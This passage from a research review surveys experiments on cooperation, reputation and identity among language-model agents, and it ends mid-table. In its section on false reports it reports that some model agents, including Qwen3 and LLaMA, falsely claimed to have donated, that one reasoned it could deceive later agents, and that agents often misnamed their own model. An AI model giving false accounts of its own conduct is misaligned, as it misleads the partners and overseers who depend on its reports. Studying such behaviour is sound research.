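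The second study, *How Memory Can Affect Collective and Cooperative Behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), placed 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash on a two-dimensional plane, where they could move around and played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Agents remembered up to three earlier encounters with each neighbour. They cooperated 90% of the time with no memory, 26% with one remembered encounter and 8% with three. These agents were given personality descriptions, such as how agreeable or anxious they were. Without the descriptions, cooperation fell less, from 96% to 51%.

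The condition without memory comes closest to a test of reputation. Agents could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating or defecting, including neighbours they had never met. This amounts to a public first-order record, one step long, and cooperation was higher than in any version that added private memories. Agents could also move away from defectors, so partner choice may explain much of this result.

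Hishiki and colleagues argue that longer memory makes the model itself interpret the past more negatively. They measured the tone of sentences that mentioned the past and found that it dropped from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with a memory of three encounters. The drop began in the first 30 steps, which they take as evidence that it did not merely reflect the later collapse of cooperation. But half of the agents began as defectors, so the first memories contained many real defections, and negative descriptions of them may simply be accurate. Liu and colleagues' replacement test could distinguish between these two explanations.

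### Can the results be reconciled?

"More history" means something different in each experiment:

| Experiment | What a longer record adds | What happened to cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Earlier donations by other agents | Grew more over the generations |
| Tewolde and colleagues, higher-order records | Earlier matches of the partner's opponents | Lower in the trust game, no clear difference in the prisoner's dilemma |
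| Tewolde and colleagues, more rounds | Older matches | Highest with the fewest rounds, but no steady trend |
| Liu and colleagues | Older rounds with the same partners | Declined in 18 of 28 combinations |
| Hishiki and colleagues | Older encounters with the same neighbour | Declined |

The clearest conflict is between the first two rows. Adding second-order information seemed to help in Vallinder and Hughes's game but not in the games of Tewolde and colleagues.

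The two experiments used mostly different models, but the published results make it hard to test whether this matters. Only GPT-4o appears in both, and Vallinder and Hughes describe the effect of shortening the trace only for Claude and Gemini. In the main prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, GPT-4o earned almost the same with either kind of record (1.58 and 1.59 points per round).

The games also require different judgments from an agent reading its partner's history. In the donor game, the recipient makes no move, so the donor only has to decide what the recipient deserves. In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, both players choose at once, and many agents also tried to predict their partner's move. Information about a partner's past opponents may help an agent decide what the partner deserves, but it adds little to predicting the partner's move, for which the partner's own recent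 choices are more useful.

Graded donations probably make records easier to use. A donor that distrusts a recipient can still give 25%, and the next reader can distinguish this from a complete refusal. The agents of Tewolde and colleagues could also hedge, since they chose a probability for each action, but the record shows only the action the software drew. An agent that cooperates with probability 90% has a three-round record with no defections only 73% of the time. The rest of the time it looks like a defector, and its partners can't tell that it usually cooperates.

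The prompts may also matter. Vallinder and Hughes explained the trace with a worked example before the game, had each agent write a strategy for using it, and repeated that strategy in every donation prompt. Tewolde and colleagues gave their agents the nested history together with the rules, and the agents had to work out how to use it in every round.

Inherited strategies may be the most important difference. Vallinder and Hughes measured how much cooperation grew over ten generations, while agents with records in the other experiment inherited nothing. Second-order information might not help an agent that sees it for the first time, but it could become useful once successful agents have passed on good rules for reading it. However, later strategies in Claude's groups put less weight on other agents' donations than early ones did, so if the extra steps helped, it was not because later donors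 relied on them more.

None of these differences explains why higher-order records reduced the trust game score by 0.24 but the prisoner's dilemma score by only 0.05. Both are two-player games with yes-or-no choices and the same amount of history, so neither text length nor the loss of graded information can account for the gap. Investing may make agents more sensitive to distant defections, perhaps because an investor is left with nothing if its partner keeps the money, but Tewolde and colleagues did not test this.

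The best length for a stranger's own history is also unknown. Vallinder and Hughes showed at most one of the recipient's decisions, while Tewolde and colleagues showed at least two rounds. Neither experiment made the comparison a designer would need first, between one past decision and several by the same stranger, in the same game and with the same model.

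## Why different models act differently on the same record

Two agents can read that a stranger refused to help in its last round, and only one of them may then help the stranger. They may disagree about whether the refusal was wrong, or agree about that but differ in how much it affects their choice. One may care more about its own record, or expect more future rounds in which that record matters. If the stranger has no record, each agent falls back on how it treats strangers in general. Researchers have measured each of these differences, but not all of them in the same models.

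### How models judge a refusal

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge a donor as onlookers. Each prompt described a donor and a recipient, and told the model that it had earlier thought the recipient was good or bad. The donor then either helped or did not, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". Five wordings, 240 ordered pairs of names and nine situations (such as a request for money to buy food) gave 10,800 prompts for each combination of the donor's action and the model's earlier opinion of the recipient.

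The share of "good" answers in each of the four cases describes the model's assessment norm. Nineteen models approved every time a donor helped a good recipient, and all except Llama 2 7B usually disapproved when a donor refused one. They disagreed about bad recipients. The table shows how often each model called the donor good, and which of the standard norms comes closest:

| Model | Refused a good recipient | Helped a bad recipient | Refused a bad recipient | Closest norm |
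|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 100% | 31% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 100% | 62% | Simple standing |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3% | 62% | 70% | Simple standing, weakly |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25% | 97% | 73% | Simple standing |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3% | 99% | 50% | Image scoring or simple standing |
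| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 46% | 1% | Shunning or image scoring |
| Llama 2 7B | 85% | 100% | 84% | None (nearly everyone is good) |
| Llama 2 13B | 16% | 100% | 53% | Image scoring or simple standing |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 61% | 1% | Image scoring, weakly |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 98% | 11% | Image scoring |
| Mistral Large | 2% | 99% | 36% | Image scoring |
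| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0% | 100% | 3% | Image scoring |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 100% | 53% | Image scoring or simple standing |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1% | 100% | 21% | Image scoring |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6% | 100% | 30% | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14% | 100% | 30% | Image scoring |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3% | 84% | 68% | Simple standing |
| Grok 2 | 0% | 72% | 51% | No clear norm |

Suppose Dana has refused everyone she has met, and Ben now refuses to help Dana. Image scoring makes Ben bad because he refused, while simple standing and stern judging leave him good because Dana deserved it. Phi-3.5 Mini would call Ben good 3% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 83% of the time. If Ben helps Dana instead, the figures are 100% and 27%, so neither choice makes both models likely to call him good. If a later donor helps only people it considers good, whether it helps Ben would probably depend on which model it runs on, even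 though the history is the same.

Pires and colleagues report that most model families, except Gemma and Llama, move from image scoring towards simple standing in newer and larger versions. Their table shows this trend, but the models compared differ in several ways at once, so the cause is hard to identify. Mistral Large is bigger than Mistral Small but about two months older, which suggests that size matters there rather than age. DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 have the same number of parameters, but R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. R1 excused 68% of refusals to bad recipients, while V3 excused 30%.

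### What the verdicts do to a donor's incentives

These percentages determine whether a self-interested donor would want to refuse a defector. Suppose that everyone shares one model's verdicts and helps only recipients with a good reputation, that b = 5 and c = 1, and that the next round counts almost as much as this one. A donor who helps gives up 1 point and can expect to gain 5 points times the increase in their chance of a good verdict, so they benefit if helping raises that chance by more than 20 percentage points. Donors will therefore want to help good recipients and refuse bad ones only if helping raises the chance by more than 20 percentage points when the recipient is good and by less than 20 when the recipient is bad.

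Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B meet both conditions. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, helping a known defector raises the donor's chance of a good reputation from 14% to 96%, so the donor does better to help everyone. Under Llama 2 7B's verdicts, the donor does better not to help even a good recipient. Helping one adds only 15 percentage points to the chance of a good verdict, a gain worth 0.75 points to a donor who gives up 1 point to help.

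Pires and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 people who adopt a model's verdicts and copy strategies that earn more. With b = 5c and verdicts that everyone shares, people helped in about 96% of encounters under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. Llama 3.3 70B's shared verdicts produced the most cooperation of any model's, but cooperation fell almost to zero when each person kept a private opinion. Under Claude 3.5 Haiku's verdicts, it stayed moderate in both cases. Theory predicts this trade-off between using context and keeping observers in agreement. The simulated people followed strategies that the researchers wrote, so the results show how the verdicts would affect a population, not how agents running on these models would behave.

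### How stable are the verdicts?

A model's verdict can change with details unrelated to the donor's conduct. Changing the gender or apparent region of the names shifted the average share of "good" verdicts by as much as almost 10 percentage points. On average, the models were more lenient towards a woman who refused a man than towards a man who refused a woman.

The situation described in the prompt mattered more. The models were almost 40% less likely to excuse refusing to help a bad recipient when the prompt described a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit of helping than when it mentioned only "help". Donor games also state costs and benefits, so models may excuse fewer refusals in those games than the table suggests.

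Some models often declined to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it had too little information to judge anyone, and Phi-4 replied that the answer depended on one's values. Both declined mostly when the donor had refused to help or when the prompt left the costs unstated. Their percentages cover only the cases they judged, and a system that forced them to answer might get different verdicts.

Pires and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts of four models. When told that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which sustains less cooperation than simple standing when everyone shares the same verdicts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, excused 44% of refusals to help bad recipients, down from 70%. When told to consider what would happen if everyone judged as it did, Llama 3.1 8B approved of only 2% of donors who helped good recipients, down from 85%. Qwen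 2.5 7B hardly responded to any of the instructions. A norm measured with one prompt is therefore a more reliable guide to some models than to others.

### Reading a partner's record and minding one's own

A model may judge a stranger to be bad and still help it. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how five small open models act on a record of past conduct in a prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

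In the reputation test, the model plays a single round against a stranger. The prompt gives the stranger's public score, from −5 to +5, and a list of recent choices that add up to it. Half of the prompts tell the model that future opponents will see its choice, and the other half tell it that the choice is anonymous. Jung and colleagues use this design to separate two things that most experiments mix together:

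- **Sensitivity to the partner's reputation** is the cooperation rate with strangers who score 3 or more, minus the rate with strangers who score −3 or less.
- **Concern for one's own reputation** is the cooperation rate when future opponents will see the choice, minus the rate when it is anonymous.

| Models | Sensitivity to the partner's reputation | Concern for own reputation | Cooperation with no record |
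|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (Qwen3-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Olmo-3-7B-Think) | 53 points | 12 points | 60% |
| Instruction-tuned (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it) | 37 points | 4 points | 20% |

Both groups responded far more to their partner's record than to the prospect of having a record themselves. That is a problem for indirect reciprocity, which works only if agents behave well because others will read about it. The instruction-tuned models sometimes even cooperated more when their choice was anonymous.

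Neither measure captures a calculation about points, though. In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the partner does, and a model that cooperates with a cooperative stranger gives up 2 points. The models seem to have treated a good record as a reason to be fair. But the reasoning models showed some opportunism when their choice was anonymous, sometimes defecting more often against strangers with a perfect score of +5 than against those with +4.

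### How much the group averages hide

Jung and colleagues report the reputation results only for two groups of models, one of three and one of two. They give results for each model in two other tests. In one, the model played 30 rounds with the same partner. Some partners followed a generous strategy and others an extortionate one, which cooperates just often enough to keep the other player cooperating while coming out ahead. In the other test, five copies of a model played each other, with or without two copies instructed to keep cooperating. The copies could see anonymous results from earlier games, so they could tell how cooperative the group had been but not who had done what.

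| Model | Extra cooperation with generous partners | Drop in cooperation after being exploited | Effect of committed cooperators on the other copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +53 points | 93 points | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +33 points | 47 points | +12 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | +2 points | 9 points | +1 point |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −12 points | −28 points | −12 points |
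| Gemma-3-12B-it | +7 points | 14 points | −9 points |

Olmo is a reasoning model, but it distinguished between partners less than Gemma did. If the reputation results vary as much within each group, the averages are a poor guide to how any particular model behaves. The last column also shows that two models can draw opposite conclusions from similar evidence about a group. With committed cooperators in the group, the other copies of Qwen cooperated more, while the other copies of Llama cooperated less.

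The labels Jung and colleagues give these patterns may be misleading. They call the instruction-tuned models passively compliant because these models keep cooperating with extortionate partners, but the prompt told the models to maximise their own score. Against the harsher of the two extortionate strategies, always cooperating earns about 1.9 points per round in the long run, compared with 1 for always defecting, so Llama's behaviour was not obviously a mistake, even though it looks submissive.

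### Acting without a record

When their choice was anonymous, the reasoning models in the reputation test cooperated with 60% of strangers they knew nothing about. In ALIGN, by contrast, none of the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models ever gave anything without gossip.

This may be partly because the reputation test included only ten trials without a record, against 1,000 with one, so the 60% is based on few decisions. The models were also smaller, and the prompts probably matter too. ALIGN tells its agents that they are self-interested and rational, whereas the standard opening in SODE tells the model to make choices that seem reasonable to it. A model's seemingly natural attitude to strangers may partly be a response to how the prompt describes it.

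This default has lasting effects because the first choices in a game become the first entries in the record. Two models could judge and respond to records in the same way and still end up with very different levels of cooperation. Groups of Claude agents with slightly less generous first generations failed to become cooperative, and Vallinder and Hughes suspected that this early difference was the reason.

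### How models weigh the future

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether their agents cooperated less when a good record had less future value. In one version of the donation game, the prompt stated how many rounds there would be. In two others, the game was endless but the discount factor was 0.1 or 0.5 instead of 0.99. Agents could gossip in every version. In theory, they should refuse to donate when they know which round is last or when the discount factor is 0.1, which is below c/b = 0.2. At 0.5 and 0.99, cooperation can be an equilibrium.

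| Model | Type, according to Zhu and colleagues | Known last round | Endless, γ = 0.1 | Endless, γ = 0.5 | Endless, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0% | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 0% | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 54% | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 52% | 65% | 73% |
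| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0% | 4% | 36% | 69% |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 2% | 1% | 97% | 98% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini follow the theory closely. GPT-4o Mini gives almost every time, whatever the conditions. Gemini refuses to give when the last round is known but otherwise hardly responds to the discount factor, and LLaMA's results follow no clear pattern.

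The prisoner's dilemma with a known last round gave a similar picture. With gossip, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 84% of the time and no other model more than 5%. Without gossip, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 23% of the time and the others never did. (The published figures for the donation game without gossip repeat GPT-4o Mini's row from the prisoner's dilemma, including a reward that is impossible in the donation game, so they are probably a copying error.)

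The threshold of 0.2 holds only if the discount applies once for each of an agent's own turns. If it applied to every round of the nine-agent game, the threshold would be about 0.7 and giving would not benefit an agent at γ = 0.5. The published scores show that the software discounted by turn. With everyone giving at γ = 0.5, GPT-4o Mini's agents averaged 3.76 points, which matches that method and is far more than discounting every round would give. But the prompt mentioned a discount over the "remaining rounds", so an agent that counted every round could have had a good reason to refuse at 0.5.

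At least one model seems to have calculated the value of cooperating. At γ = 0.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner wrote that cooperating was worth about 2 points, which matches the grim trigger formula, (0.5 × 5 − 1)/(1 − 0.25) = 2. At γ = 0.1, it wrote that the damage to its reputation would lose it less than the 1 point it saved by refusing. However, the prompt behind ALIGN's main results included advice on finding equilibria, which for games with a known end was to reason backwards from the last round. Zhu and colleagues removed this advice only in endless games, so it is unclear whether the models would have defected without it in games with a known end.

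Zhu and colleagues call GPT-4o Mini's generosity irrational, which is true for a single agent whose refusal wouldn't change what the others do. But its agents did better as a group, earning an average of 1.92 discounted points at γ = 0.1, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's agents earned nothing.

### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, and cooperate when doing so raises their payoff. They contrast their findings with the view that stronger reasoning makes models less cooperative, for which they cite *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 paper by Piedrahita and colleagues about public goods games.

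When the last round was known, the reasoning models cooperated less than 1% of the time on average, and the chat models 38%. At γ = 0.1 the rates were 14% and 50%, but at γ = 0.99 they were almost equal, at 85% and 87%.

The distinction between the two types is less clear than these averages suggest. When the last round was known, only two of the four chat models, GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA, ever cooperated. Kimi cooperated 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, where a model that followed incentives would defect. Kimi and Qwen3 also have "Instruct" in their names, which usually marks a model tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. That leaves DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini as the clear reasoning models, and both fit the argument.

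The best comparison for the effect of reasoning is between DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode on and off. With thinking on, it cooperated less at γ = 0.1 (0% against 27%) and slightly more at γ = 0.99 (100% against 94%). Both changes moved it towards the theoretical prediction. But both versions never cooperated when the last round was known, and even at γ = 0.1 their cooperation rates were much closer to each other than to GPT-4o Mini's. Reasoning explains some of the variation between models, but probably not most of it.

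The two positions may also be compatible. In a public goods game without reputations, a model sensitive to incentives should free ride. One could test this directly by giving reasoning models individual records in a public goods game and letting others act on those records.

Jung and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that reasoning models miscalculate their incentives. In the 30-round game, Qwen3-8B assumed that its partner would cooperate with some fixed probability p. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. This reasoning is correct for a single round, but it ignores how the model's choice affects its partner's next move. Against the more generous of the two generous strategies, always defecting earns about 2.2 points per round in the long run, while always cooperating earns 3.

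To test this, Jung and colleagues added one sentence reminding the model that the best choice in a single round may not give the highest total score. Qwen's extra cooperation with generous partners rose from 53 to 80 points, while Llama's barely changed, from −12 to −10. So at least one reasoning model could reciprocate more than it did without the reminder. ALIGN's prompts already describe the agent as far-sighted and instruct it to maximise its reward over all remaining rounds, which may be why its reasoning models defended their reputations without a reminder. Jung and colleagues did not try the sentence in their reputation test, so it might not make models give more weight to their own records.

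### What has been tested and what is conjecture

Researchers have changed how a model responds without changing its weights by varying the instructions in the prompt, the stated discount factor, whether the last round is known or, for DeepSeek-V3.1, the thinking mode.

The explanations that refer to training are conjectures. Jung and colleagues link the behaviour of instruction-tuned models to training that rewards immediately helpful answers. Pires and colleagues suppose that assessment norms emerge as a by-product of training. Zhu and colleagues think their agents may have learned human ideas about reputation and punishment from text. All three explanations are plausible, but none of these teams trained a model differently to see whether its behaviour changed. One way to check would be to give the same records to a model before and after instruction tuning. Publishing results for each model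 separately would also help, because an average over two or three models can easily make one model's peculiarity look like a property of the whole type.

### Newer models

Willis and colleagues showed that newer models still act differently in group games where agents have no individual records. Tewolde and colleagues found that models also earned different amounts in the prisoner's dilemma when they had the same kind of record. Neither team measured which norms the models applied or how much weight they gave their own records, so it is still unknown whether newer models differ mainly in how they judge a record or in how they act on it.

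## False reports, new names and swapped models

A reputation helps later partners only if the record behind it is true and still belongs to the agent that earned it. Researchers have tested false reports among language-model agents, but ALIGN and RepuNet both gave every agent a fixed name. Most of what we know about changing identities therefore comes from economic theory.

### Defectors and colluders

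Zhu and colleagues first planted an agent that always refused to give and never posted a message. Recipients described its refusals in a mostly negative tone, and the other agents gave it less as these reports accumulated. This was an easy case because the planted agent never disputed the complaints.

A harder test included two colluders that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the regular agents earned more on average than the colluders. This comparison does not measure how much cooperation the colluders' messages destroyed, because both groups could have earned less than they would have without the attack.

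The colluders may also have had little opportunity to help each other. In the nine-agent donation game, each pair meets only once and only the recipient posts a message. If the test kept that schedule, the two colluders refused eight times. Honest recipients could report seven of those refusals, so a colluder could cover for the other with false praise only once. The colluders could also falsely accuse seven honest donors, but those accusations would make up only a quarter of the 28 reports about honest agents. Colluders who could deal with each other as often as they liked would have much more influence. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes one form of this attack, in which a single agent creates several identities to manipulate ratings or trade with itself.

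### Checking gossip against experience

Zhu and colleagues report that capable agents compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted invented criticism. Although no pair meets twice, an agent can use its experience with a partner to judge whether that partner is a reliable witness. If Ana gives to Rob and he then posts that she refused, she has good reason to doubt what he writes about others. Everyone else can only compare Rob's accusation with what Ana's other recipients wrote about her.

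This check becomes less useful once honest agents start refusing Rob, because he can then truthfully report that they refused him. Readers have to recognise those refusals as justified punishment.

Zhu and colleagues do not count how often agents made such comparisons. Without private notes, six of the eight models still gave almost every time, but that test had no colluders. The notes may matter more when some of the gossip is false.

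Some agents posted false messages without being instructed to. One Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite recipient praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused. A Qwen3 recipient condemned a donor that had given, and advised others not to help it. Neither message obviously benefited its writer, so both look more like mistakes than strategy. Zhu and colleagues describe such messages as occasional, so the high cooperation in their main experiments is evidence only that ALIGN can sustain cooperation despite a few errors.

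### Donors who report on themselves

In another version of the donation game, donors could post their own account of what they had done, true or false, alongside the recipient's message. The last column gives the share of rounds in which the donor's account was true.

| Model | Cooperation, only recipients report | Cooperation, donors report too | True accounts by donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 73% | 88% |
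| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| Average | 86% | 58% | 71% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. That is true compared with no gossip, but three models did far worse than when only recipients reported. LLaMA's donors gave 15% of the time and reported truthfully 15% of the time. If they were truthful about their gifts, they must have reported nearly every refusal as a gift.

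One Qwen3 donor refused to give but claimed that it had. It expected the recipient to report the refusal truthfully, and reasoned that later agents would not know which account to believe. Those agents could avoid being misled by believing the recipient, since only the donor gains directly from a false report.

The groups that reported falsely also earned less. Qwen3's agents earned nothing and LLaMA's averaged 2.2 discounted points, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's earned 15.4. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the strategy short-sighted. But all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the result does not show whether a single dishonest agent would do worse among honest ones. The longer prompt may also have contributed to the drop, since other prompt changes had already strongly affected how Kimi and LLaMA behaved.

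### Cheap names and the cost to newcomers

A defector can escape even an accurate record by taking a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed this problem for the early internet. In its model, random pairs of players play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its partner loses 1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can read the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

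If names are fixed, players can sustain cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. If players can change names freely, one can defect, take a new name and be trusted as a newcomer, earning 2 points every round instead of 1.

Players can prevent this by making newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans defect against newcomers some of the time, and newcomers cooperate anyway. Suppose that α is 0.1, the population is large, and veterans defect in a fraction r of these meetings. A newcomer has a 90% chance of meeting a veteran and loses 2 points whenever the veteran defects, so it earns 1 − 1.8r on average. A veteran has a 10% chance of meeting a newcomer and gains an extra point when it defects, so it earns 1 + 0.1r. A player that defects and changes its name gains 1 point now and, if it is still in the game next round (a 90% chance), loses 1.9r. The trick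 stops paying when

0.9 × 1.9r ≥ 1,

so veterans must defect against about 58% of the newcomers they meet. Each time they do, the newcomer loses 2 points and the veteran gains only 1. The average payoff drops from 1 to about 0.95 per round, and each player loses about half a point over its time in the game.

Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which players distrust newcomers. Distrust of newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can freely take new names, and it affects honest newcomers as well as dishonest ones.

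The donor game has the same problem. *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) extends Nowak and Sigmund's model with defectors who change their names after every meeting. Discriminators help recipients they know to have a good image, and they help strangers with probability p. When good and bad images are equally common at the start, discriminators can win only if p is below one half. Once the defectors are gone, discriminators still help only a fraction p of the time, so the caution that protected them continues to lower their payoffs.

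That loss depends on image scoring, which gives donors a bad image for refusing a stranger. If donors could refuse strangers without penalty, recognised 90% of recipients and helped 20% of the rest, they would give 92% of the time, compared with 20% under image scoring.

Whether a new name would benefit a language-model agent depends on how the other models treat strangers. In a few trials by Jung and colleagues, reasoning models cooperated more than half the time with strangers who had no record. If donors in Feldman and Chuang's game cooperated with strangers that often, the defectors would win.

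Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid distrusting newcomers. One is to charge an entry fee for each name, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from renaming may keep poor ones out. The other is for a trusted intermediary to issue each person a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, at most one per community. Players then distrust anyone without one. Encryption can prevent the intermediary from learning which name belongs to whom, so people can have a lasting reputation and stay anonymous.

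### When the model behind a name changes

An operator can keep a language-model agent's name while replacing the model, prompt or memory behind it, so a permanent name is not enough. Providers withdraw old models, so an agent that lasts for years will probably have to change models.

Suppose an agent has given on all of its last 20 turns as donor. Its operator then replaces the model with a cheaper one that never gives. Three simple ways of summarising its record respond very differently:

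| Refusals since the swap | Image score | Share of all turns on which it gave | Gifts in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 100% | 3 |
| 1 | +19 | 95% | 2 |
| 3 | +17 | 87% | 0 |
| 10 | +10 | 67% | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

If the others help anyone with a positive score and roles alternate, the agent will receive 19 more gifts, worth 95 points at b = 5, without giving anything. A donor that reads only the last three turns would notice the change much sooner. But if the new model gives 60% of the time, the image score will keep rising on average and never reveal the change, and the three-turn record will show only gifts 22% of the time.

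Replacing an agent's prompt or memory can change its behavior as much as replacing the model. In ALIGN, removing the private notes stopped Kimi and Qwen3 from giving and made Gemini much more generous. A record attached to a model's name would not have reflected either change.

Noting the date of a model change in an agent's record would let readers give less weight to older entries without discarding them. Erasing the record at each change would make the agent a newcomer that has to earn trust again, so operators would have a reason to delay upgrades or hide them.

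A record of an agent's past behaviour helps others predict what it will do, and it gives an operator who benefits from the agent's good name a reason to protect that reputation. The prediction depends on the model, prompt and memory that produced the past behaviour, so the old record no longer predicts what the agent will do after a swap. The incentive remains if the same operator still chooses those components and benefits from the agent's reputation.

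### One model behind many names

Many agents can also run on the same model. A hash (digital fingerprint) of the model's weights can identify them as a group, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that it cannot tell one agent from another. The hash might help a partner predict how an agent with no record will behave, although agents with the same weights can have different prompts.

Asking an agent which model it runs on is unreliable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind attacks by agents, used traps that asked the calling agent to name its model. Of 16,925 answers from fifteen models, 7,854 (46%) named the wrong model. Six of the ten most common wrong names belonged to models that are no longer available, so the errors look more like guesses than attempts at disguise. The share might differ in ordinary trade, but a partner would still do better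 to get the model's name from the company that runs the agent.

### Proposed identifiers and ratings

Several proposals would give agents identifiers that other parties can look up. They differ in what the identifier attaches to, and the evidence for them so far does not include a test of whether identifiers make agents cooperate.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances, such as a single chat session, together with information about the system. An identifier that ends with the session is useful for tracing an incident but doesn't last long enough to build a reputation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. An agent could take its reputation from one marketplace to another only if both could connect its records to the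 same identifier.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that partners could require an identifier before dealing with an agent. It also notes that identifiers can be stolen, and a thief could then exploit a good reputation someone else had earned.

*AICID* (2026) presents an early prototype that keeps records of AI systems that contribute to scientific papers, rather than of traders. Each record includes the base model, its version and the human operator. If the operator kept the record up to date, a reader could see when the model had changed and who was responsible for it.

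ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, would add public ratings, with separate registries for identity, reputation and validation. But on a blockchain, anyone can create new identities cheaply. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model an agent that can preserve its reputation or cheat once and start again from a worse position. A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but it also brings in larger orders that the agent can steal.

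Suppose a trusted agent handles orders worth 100 points and earns 5 on each. If it keeps the money from one order and returns under a new name, it profits unless rebuilding its business costs it more than 20 orders' worth of earnings. A deposit that the agent loses if it cheats would make theft less attractive, but Gatta and colleagues note that a deposit also makes honest work more expensive and can affect how much effort an honest agent puts in.

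### Groups that mix models

In a real marketplace, agents running on different models would read the same records. Zhu and colleagues tested each of their eight models in a separate group. They left populations with unequal abilities or changing membership to future work. Willis and colleagues mixed models, but their agents had no individual records.

Results from groups that use a single model can be misleading about mixed groups. At a discount factor of 0.1, GPT-4o Mini's agents always gave and did better as a group than DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's, which never gave. If one DeepSeek agent joined the GPT-4o Mini group and no agent changed its behaviour, the DeepSeek agent would earn more than any of the others, because it would receive their gifts without giving any. It is uncertain whether the others would respond to reports of its refusals, since GPT-4o Mini gave almost every time in every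 version of the donation game with gossip.

Members of a mixed group could also disagree about which refusals to excuse, so a donor might lose its reputation with some of them for punishing a defector. An experiment could examine both problems by putting two models in one group with a shared log, then replacing the model behind one of the names halfway through and counting how many rounds the others take to notice.

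## Separating the effect of memory from the effect of the model

To find out how much cooperation comes from memory, an experimenter can run the same game twice with the same model and prompt, once with a record of the partner's past and once without. The difference between the two cooperation rates is the effect of memory for that model in that setup. In ALIGN's donation game, GPT-4o Mini gave 36% of the time without gossip, which is its baseline, and 99% of the time with it, so gossip added 63 percentage points.

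With several models, the results can be divided into three parts. The memory effect is the average gain in cooperation from adding the record. The model effect is how much more or less one model cooperates than the others, averaged over the conditions with and without the record. The interaction is how much the record's effect differs between models.

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never gave without gossip and always gave with it, so gossip accounts for the whole difference. But the gain still depends on the model, because a model that ignored the gossip would not have given more.

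### The calculation for eight models

The cooperation rates that Zhu and colleagues published for the donation game are enough to separate the effect of memory from the effect of the model, though they do not do this themselves. The last column shows each model's gain as a share of the largest gain possible for it, since a model that already gives 36% of the time can add at most 64 percentage points.

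| Model | Without gossip | With gossip | Gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 94 points | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 63 points | 98% |
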